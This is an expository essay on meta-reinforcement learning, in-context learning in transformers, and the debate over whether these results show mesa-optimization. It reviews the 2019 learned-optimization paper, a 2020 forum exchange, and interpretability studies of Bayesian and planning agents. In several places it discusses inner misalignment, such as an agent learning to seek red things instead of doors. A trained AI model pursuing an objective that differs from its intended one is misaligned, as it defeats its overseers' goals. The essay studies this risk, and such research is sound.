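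Other recent work is still at the stage of comparing models with recordings. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes a meta-reinforcement learning agent trained on a choice task that monkeys had done. The agent's internal activity alternated between the values of the two options, as the monkeys' orbitofrontal activity had. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific mechanism, in which separate groups of neurons represent different moments in the future and the network settles into a consistent plan. They write that it remains unknown how neural circuits implement planning. The division between slow plasticity and fast activity now has some experimental support, but dopamine's part in creating it is still mostly conjecture.

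### In-context learning in transformers

Language models also learn without changing their weights. Most of them are transformers, which keep their recent input, the context, available and use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier parts of it. An LSTM instead compresses the past into one running state. A language model given a few examples of a new task in its context can often do the task, which researchers call in-context learning. This was surprising because developers had trained the models only to predict text.

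In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro, Wang and five colleagues looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They used about 1,600 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence showed eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

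In a "bursty" sequence, the character the model had to label had already appeared three times in the context. The model could get the right answer either by copying the label from the context or by using the label learned in earlier training. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random, so the context seldom helped.

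Since the two strategies agree during training, the researchers separated them afterwards:

| Test | What the context contains | What the model has to use | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Four drawings each of two new characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1 | The examples in front of it | 1 in 2 |
| In-weights learning | Familiar characters with their usual labels, but not the one in question | What it memorised in training | Usually 1 in 1,600 |

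Models trained on burstier data did better on the in-context test and worse on the in-weights one. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect. With more characters, each one comes up less often, so memorising it helps less. Both conditions were necessary, as burstiness didn't produce in-context learning when there were too few characters.

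In one experiment, the models also relied more on context when each character had more possible labels. The label in use could change between sequences but not within a sequence. Greater variety among the drawings of each character also favoured in-context learning. This surprised the researchers, since variety makes the task harder, but it hindered memorisation more than in-context learning.

In these experiments, no model was good at both tests. Language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that this was because some words are much more frequent than others. They made the frequency of the character at rank x proportional to 1/x^α. At α = 0, all characters are equally common. At α = 1, with 12,800 characters, the ten most common account for about 29 per cent of the draws, and most of the others are very rare. Near α = 1, the models memorised the common characters, but never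 the rare ones, and still learned new characters from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow roughly α = 1, though the researchers warned that the best value may depend on the details of training.

In the 2022 experiments, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs the same size as the transformer never learned in context above chance, despite a wide search of training settings. LSTMs did learn new tasks with frozen weights in Wang's 2016 work, but there the bandit tasks forced them to use their recent history, whereas in the character task they could improve by memorising labels. The 2022 result therefore concerns which networks pick up in-context learning when they have an alternative, not whether LSTMs are capable of it.

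*Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that, besides burstiness, the examples in a context have to differ in how closely they relate to the question. Without that contrast, a model may learn to copy labels from the context indiscriminately. Chan's team had guarded against a simple form of this problem by including a second repeated character.

### Why the ability can fade

Chan's team stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million steps. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, even though every training sequence was bursty and the strategy would still have worked. The training loss kept falling throughout, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the decline.

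Making the network deeper did not reliably prevent the decline. Using more characters slowed it, a moderately uneven distribution delayed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. The decline also appeared when the team replaced the drawings with word representations from a language model, but this does not show that a full language model loses the ability.

One explanation is that the two strategies compete. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model generalises from context when the circuit for doing so becomes useful before the model has memorised the training tasks. This explains the effect of having many characters, but not why a strategy that is going to lose appears at all.

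Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the competing strategies also help each other. They reduced the problem to a two-layer transformer and a context of two labelled drawings. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy. It had memorised which label belonged to which character, but could use that knowledge only if the right label appeared somewhere in the context, even beside the wrong drawing. It scored 98.7 per cent on a test of this kind but barely beat chance on the pure in-weights test.

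While the network learns from context, its first layer adds to each label some information about the drawing just before it. The second layer finds the label whose drawing matches the question and copies that label to the output. Later in training, the first layer attends to the label instead of the drawing, probably retrieving stored information about the character that goes with it. The second layer changes little. When the researchers put its final version into copies of the network from earlier in training, those copies behaved much as before.

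This sharing explains why in-context learning appears even though it eventually loses to the hybrid strategy. When labels were reshuffled in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a fresh network learned very slowly. It learned fast when it was given the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. As the hybrid strategy slowly forms, it builds a component that in-context learning needs, and in-context learning emerges before the hybrid strategy has fully formed.

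The team reduced this to a small mathematical model, in which training minimises

L = (‖a*⊗b*⊗c* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d*⊗b*⊗c* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The vectors a, b and c represent the parts of the in-context strategy. The hybrid strategy shares b and c but has d in place of a. Stars mark the values that training has to find, and ⊗ combines the vectors so that a strategy works only when all its parts are right. The last term makes a and d compete, and a positive μ makes the in-context strategy slightly worse in the long run. The vector a forms sooner because it has 20 entries, while d has 160. In simulations, a nearly reached its target and then fell back to zero as d replaced it, much as in-context learning had faded in the transformer.

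If μ were zero, the faster strategy should win permanently. The researchers reasoned that in-context learning was at a disadvantage because it had to match two different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid strategy relied on a label that never changed. When they put an exact copy of the drawing to be labeled in the context, in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer transformer. This successful prediction is good support for the explanation, at least in small networks trained on this one type of task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies the same design to other ways of building transformers, with 40 million training steps where both strategies can work and 1 million where only in-context learning can.

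### From given examples to exploration

The character task is supervised learning, so training uses the correct label whatever the model guessed. In meta-reinforcement learning, the only feedback a network gets is the reward for its own action, and its actions determine what it observes next. It therefore has to learn how to collect evidence as well as how to use it. Chan's transformers did not choose which drawings they were shown, so nothing in their training corresponds to Wang's network accepting a lower reward on one pull to identify the best arm.

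*Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2025, with Wang as last author) tested whether general-purpose language models can explore in this sense without training on the task. In the easier setting, a model had to find which property of an object, such as its colour, earned a reward. Most models chose their tests almost as efficiently as possible. When the reward depended on two properties together, most did clearly worse, although Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the best possible score.

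The harder setting was a text version of Alchemy, a game that Wang and others had published in 2021 to test meta-learning. The player uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones. Hidden rules determine what each potion does, and they change only after each ten-trial episode, so a good player experiments early and uses what it has learned in later trials. With no help, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, by a smaller margin, o4-mini beat a simple strategy that uses no memory, which reinforcement learning agents had failed to do in 2021 after a billion episodes of training. But no model improved significantly over the ten trials. Gemini's flat result is partly due to its strong performance on the first trial, which left less room to improve.

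When Sawyer and colleagues asked the models to write a summary after each trial, all of them except o4-mini improved within the episode. The weights were the same with and without the summaries, so these models could already use the information once it was summarized. They had failed to extract it from a long record of their own actions without being asked.

In a final test, the hidden rules changed halfway through without warning. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered fully, but only with summaries and some advance information about the game. Without these, their performance collapsed. ChatGPT-4o learned the original rules well but failed to learn the new ones. These results come from ten episodes per condition and from models from 2024 and 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. They do show that a model can learn a task from context and then fail to notice that the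 task has changed.

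## Whether the results are evidence for mesa-optimization

### The citation in the 2019 paper

Wang's 2016 paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn*, entered the alignment literature through *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the word "mesa-optimizer". In their review of related work, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues cited Wang's paper and *RL²*, and wrote that such research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research".

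This statement is about closeness, and Hubinger and colleagues are careful in the text around it, saying that Wang's group "claim" to have produced a network with its own optimization procedure. They summarise the argument as being that the network must be running a learning procedure internally, because it copes with very varied environments without retraining. But the 2019 definition of an optimizer depends on internal structure, so good behaviour in many environments can't settle whether the network is one. In a less guarded footnote elsewhere in the paper, they say that *RL²* and another study "demonstrate" that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms.

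Hubinger and colleagues were agnostic about whether the systems of the time were mesa-optimizers. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in more advanced systems and thought it would be hard to tell whether any given model was a mesa-optimizer, since networks are difficult to interpret and "optimizer" has no precise general definition.

They also gave a theoretical reason to pay attention to training on many tasks. They measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the set of possible policies. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of task, each needing a different policy. It can spend f(x) of them on building a model that supplies x bits of its own in every task. The rest goes into ready-made responses, which have to cover all N kinds, so each task receives

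(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose training has a total optimization power P of 1,000, and giving the model x units of its own optimizing ability uses f(x) = 10x² of that total. With 20 kinds of task, the best x is 1, and almost all the power goes into ready-made responses. With 200 kinds, the best x is 10, and all the power goes into the model's own ability. More varied tasks therefore favour models that do more of the work themselves, and meta-reinforcement learning deliberately trains on varied tasks.

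However, the formula doesn't distinguish search from other ways of supplying those bits. In the two-armed bandit, the player needs only one bit per task to identify the better arm, and a simple count supplies that bit without any search.

### The forum debate of August 2020

In August 2020, Adam Scholl posted notes on an interview with Matthew Botvinick to an online forum about AI alignment. Botvinick had described how his group trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks and found that a second learning algorithm had emerged inside it, though nobody had set out to build one. According to Botvinick, this is unavoidable whenever a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes that memory, and the tasks are related. Scholl took this and the 2018 prefrontal paper as tentative evidence that mesa-optimization is a strong attractor, meaning that training tends to produce it unless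 something prevents it.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this was very basic reinforcement learning theory. If an agent can't observe everything that matters, its best policy has to depend on what it has seen so far. An agent playing the video game Pong looks at where the ball is before moving the paddle, and a bandit player looks at which arms have given rewards. Researchers happen to call the second kind of policy a "learning algorithm" because there is a long literature on designing such policies for bandits.

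Shah thought the results were close to zero evidence that a network's weights will come to encode a search algorithm. He distinguished this from the claim that a trained policy will learn without further changes to its weights, which he couldn't imagine being false of any intelligent system produced by reinforcement learning.

Scholl answered that the researchers seemed surprised. Most were neuroscientists by training, but nearly all had published on machine learning before, so ignorance of the basics probably didn't explain their surprise. The OpenAI paper on RL² had also described its network as learning in its hidden activations. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that the finding was trivial, but it doesn't address Shah's objection, which concerned what was inside the network rather than what people expected. The surprise is also hard to reconcile with the published work, since the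 2016 paper describes a deliberate procedure, and Hochreiter and his co-authors had trained an LSTM to learn with fixed weights in 2001.

Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper, agreed with Shah on the main point. He had upvoted Scholl's post, but said that nothing in it was new and that it wasn't evidence about the internal structure of models. In a related discussion, he explained why learning has to happen inside the network. The outer algorithm can correct an action only after the network has taken it and received a reward. If a good action depends on evidence from the current episode, the network has to process that evidence itself. Shah agreed that this was the same as his own point. A forum curator who had chosen the post for wider attention later withdrew that endorsement because of Shah's reply.

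Other participants argued about how sophisticated the inner algorithm was. Nevan Wichers suggested that a crude rule might be enough, such as usually picking whichever image had brought the most reward over the last ten steps and otherwise picking at random. Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, replied that researchers in the field usually make a stronger claim, that the networks perform a compressed form of Bayesian inference by updating a few sufficient statistics. The papers Gwern cited included a theoretical one from 2019 by Pedro Ortega, Wang and others.

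Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, asked whether such systems learn new tasks or only locate ones they already know. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the language model GPT-3 probably uses the arithmetic examples in its prompt to identify the task, not to learn arithmetic. A network trained on thousands of two-armed bandits may likewise only need to find out which of them it is facing. Demski also used weather prediction to show that the distinction is blurred. A model needs only a fixed rule if rain always lasts exactly two days. If longer wet spells become steadily more likely to continue, the same kind of rule begins to look like learning, because the forecasts improve with each rainy day. If the pattern itself keeps changing, a good forecaster needs something close to a general learning algorithm, but none of these cases requires a new agent to appear inside the model.

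Wang's bandit networks are probably closer to the fixed-rule end. They did well when new tasks shared the structure of the training tasks and worse when the arms were no longer linked, as one would expect of a system that identifies each task as one of a familiar family.

### Search and control

Much of the disagreement came from the word "optimizer". In an earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, Demski had divided optimizers into selectors and controllers and observed that the 2019 paper covers only one of these types. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* summarises the division by saying that selectors generate and compare an explicit set of options, while controllers usually have no such set and act directly on the world. A chess program that examines thousands of lines of play is a selector. A thermostat is a controller, since it turns the heating on when the room is cold without comparing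 the temperatures it could produce.

Demski applied the distinction to learned models. "Mesa-search" is selection inside a trained network, as in the 2019 definition, and "mesa-control" is the kind of optimization a thermostat does. Mesa-control sounds less worrying because a controller need not plan with a model of the world. Demski thought an inner reinforcement learning algorithm complicated this picture, because it might contain no search yet still adapt to new circumstances and produce clever behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

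He first called the results significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing systems. After the exchange with Shah, he revised this to a small amount of evidence, though thinking it through had still made him expect more inner alignment problems. Shah found it hard to see how anyone could have expected systems not to become better at adapting.

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper focuses on search because they were concerned with systems that push the world in a consistent direction. In an unfamiliar setting, a system that selects among options by a fixed standard should keep finding options that score well, while a controller may stop working. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. If the assumption is wrong, a network could fall outside their definition of mesa-optimization and still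 be dangerous, so showing that Wang's networks don't search would not by itself show that systems like them are harmless.

### The argument that ordinary training is enough

Conjecture, an AI safety company, took up the question again two and a half years later. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) lists four conditions under which an inner reinforcement learning algorithm can form:

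- The agent's observations carry information about reward.
- They also carry information about its past actions.
- It has a memory that lasts from step to step.
- It trains on a distribution of tasks.

According to the post, most reinforcement learning already meets these conditions. In a typical game, the agent can see the effects of its actions and whether it is getting closer to a reward. Bandits are an exception, so Wang's group had to supply the last action and reward as inputs. Useful agents generally have memory, and an agent without memory can sometimes leave traces in its environment and read them later.

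Even one maze can count as many tasks. The agent may start from different places, begin with a different internal state, or choose its moves partly at random and so reach the same corner by different routes. Conjecture calls this last argument "somewhat pedantic". It stretches the idea of a task distribution a long way. An agent that always faces the same maze can do well by memorising it, wherever it starts, and gains little from working out which maze it is in.

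The worry in the post is about agents that search or plan, not about inner learning algorithms in themselves. It offers only "weak indications" of such agents. One is an earlier study of agents that behaved as if they were planning. Another is the 2018 theory that the prefrontal cortex is a meta-reinforcement learning system. If it is, and it also plans, then larger artificial systems of this kind might plan too. The theory has since gained some experimental support, but the step from brains to larger networks is still an analogy.

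The remaining argument is mathematical and comes from the 2019 paper by Ortega, Wang and others. Let ψ stand for the hidden facts about the current task. Training pushes the agent's policy towards

P(a | history) = ∫ P(a | ψ, history) · P(ψ | history) dψ

A process resembling planning could compute this by taking several possible worlds ψ, working out the best action a in each, and weighting the answers by how likely each world is.

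But the equation specifies a result, not how to compute it. In the two-armed example, ψ has only two values, "left is better" and "right is better". After two wins on the left, the count n is 2, and the integral gives 0.9 for the left arm. A network can get the same number from 3ⁿ/(1 + 3ⁿ) without simulating either world. Conjecture concedes that agents might learn heuristics that approximate the whole integral at once. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect history-dependent behaviour almost everywhere, but very little reason to expect planning.

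### Three things "mesa-optimizer" can mean

Separating the possible meanings of "mesa-optimizer" resolves much of the 2020 argument. If a mesa-optimizer is any trained model that learns within a task, Wang's networks qualify, and her frozen-weight tests are direct and convincing evidence of it. By the same standard, every language model that picks up a task from its prompt is a mesa-optimizer.

Wang's results are weak evidence for mesa-optimization if the term requires explicit search, as it does in the 2019 definition. The two-step task was her group's main attempt to detect planning, but a fixed habit tied to a belief about the hidden state explains the networks' choices at least as well as planning does. The bandit network that gave up reward to find the target arm may not have been planning either. The informative arm was always in the same place, so training could have built in the rule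 "pull this arm first".

The sense of mesa-optimization that matters most for safety is the pursuit of an objective that can differ from the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, which might learn to seek red things. To find out whether it did, the experimenter has to put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

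Wang's group did not run a test of this kind. Her networks failed outside their training conditions, for example when networks trained on linked arms were given independent ones, but an incorrect inference about the arms explains that without any change of goal. The simulated dopamine manipulations can be read the same way, because those networks followed a false signal about reward.

### Evidence from inside trained networks

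Two months after the forum debate, a DeepMind team published *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020), a study of what meta-trained networks compute. Vladimir Mikulik, one of its joint first authors, had also co-written the 2019 mesa-optimization paper, and the team thanked Wang and Botvinick for comments. The team trained LSTMs on 14 small tasks whose optimal behaviour is known. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation, such as the next toss of a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, and episodes in all 14 tasks lasted 20 steps. Across ten training runs and 500 test episodes per task, the networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

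Mikulik and colleagues compared mechanisms as well as behaviour, using the concept of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ maps each state of N to a state of M that gives the same output, and the two states still correspond under φ after both machines receive the same new input. They trained a small network to act as φ and measured its errors on new episodes.

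The optimal agents simulated the trained LSTMs well, but the LSTMs did not always simulate the optimal agents well, probably because the LSTMs retain more information than necessary. The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the optimal agent the same count, but may leave an LSTM in two different states, and φ can't map one count to both. Matching states alone would be weak evidence, because even untrained networks often did well on that measure, since a random recurrent network already gives most histories different states. The outputs matched only with training, which is good support for Gwern's description of compressed Bayesian inference, at least in tasks this small.

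It is not evidence of search, though, and the optimal bandit player shows why. Let c be its record of wins and losses on both arms, and c′ the record after the next pull. The value of pulling arm a is

Q(a | c) = Σ_r p(r | a, c) · [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(a′ | c′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible rewards r. An agent could work through this tree of possible futures before every pull, and it would then be searching. The optimal agents in the study didn't do this. The researchers had calculated Gittins indices in advance, and the agent pulled whichever arm had the higher index. A network can therefore match an optimal agent state for state while all the searching, if there was any, happened before the episode began.

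A study of transformers claims mesa-optimization outright. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained networks to continue sequences of vectors. In the simplest version, each vector s was the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so a network could not memorise the answer and had to estimate the rule from context. A good estimate Φ makes this error small:

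L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{i+1} − Φ s_i‖²

Suppose the sequence begins 1, 2, with single numbers in place of vectors. Starting from the estimate Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives a new estimate of 0 + (2 − 0 × 1) × 1 = 2, so the prediction for the next number is 2 × 2 = 4. A simplified attention layer, without the usual nonlinear step, does the same arithmetic in a different order. It multiplies the current number by the earlier one to measure their similarity, 2 × 1 = 2, then multiplies the result by the number that followed the earlier one, which again gives 4.

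Trained networks with a single layer of this kind carried out the one-step calculation almost exactly. In deeper versions, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 with almost no loss, which shows how regular the learned algorithm was. They found the compressed version hard to interpret, so they used linear probes, simple models that try to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. The probes predicted the next vector more accurately at each successive layer. The prediction errors of full seven-layer transformers also fell with longer context in nearly the same way as those of a seven-step optimization algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for its own performance and not to imitate the transformers. The evidence for full transformers is therefore a close resemblance to an optimization algorithm rather than the near-exact match found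 in the single layer.

Von Oswald and colleagues call their system "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs". It improves an internal estimate according to a definite internal objective, which no one has shown Wang's networks to do. It is debatable whether one fixed step of arithmetic amounts to searching through options. The internal objective is also innocuous, since it measures errors in predicting the sequence, as the training objective does.

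One result does show an inner objective carrying over to a setting where it fits badly. The researchers gave a trained transformer a list of separate examples, each an input followed by its answer. The network kept relating every item to the one before it, so it used each answer as if it helped predict the next, unrelated input. Its predictions got slightly worse before they improved. Placing an extra, trained token between the examples removed much of the problem.

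The best evidence for planning in reinforcement learning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one wrong push. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that search would be most useful in varied, branching problems like chess, where ready-made responses are not enough. Conjecture had called in its post for someone to examine the internals of agents that merely behaved like planners. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies DRC, an agent whose design and training include no planning algorithm.

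They first used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, then followed how plans formed in the agent's activations. Finally, they altered those plans and found that the agent's behaviour changed as a result. This last step, which the two-step task lacked, shows that the agent uses the plans and doesn't merely act as though it had them. The plans emerged in training together with an ability to benefit from extra computing time before acting. The learned procedure closely resembled a bidirectional search, which works forward from the current position and backward from the goal, with many parts running in parallel.

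DRC comes much closer to the 2019 definition than anything in Wang's experiments. It also removes one possible objection to her group's reading of the two-step task, since model-free training evidently can produce a planner. Whether it does probably depends on the problem. A bandit player can manage with a few counts, while a Sokoban player who relies on fixed habits will soon push a box into a corner. But knowing that an agent plans doesn't reveal what it would plan for if solving the puzzle and earning the reward required different actions. To find that out, researchers would need a Sokoban test that separates the two goals, equivalent to the blue door.
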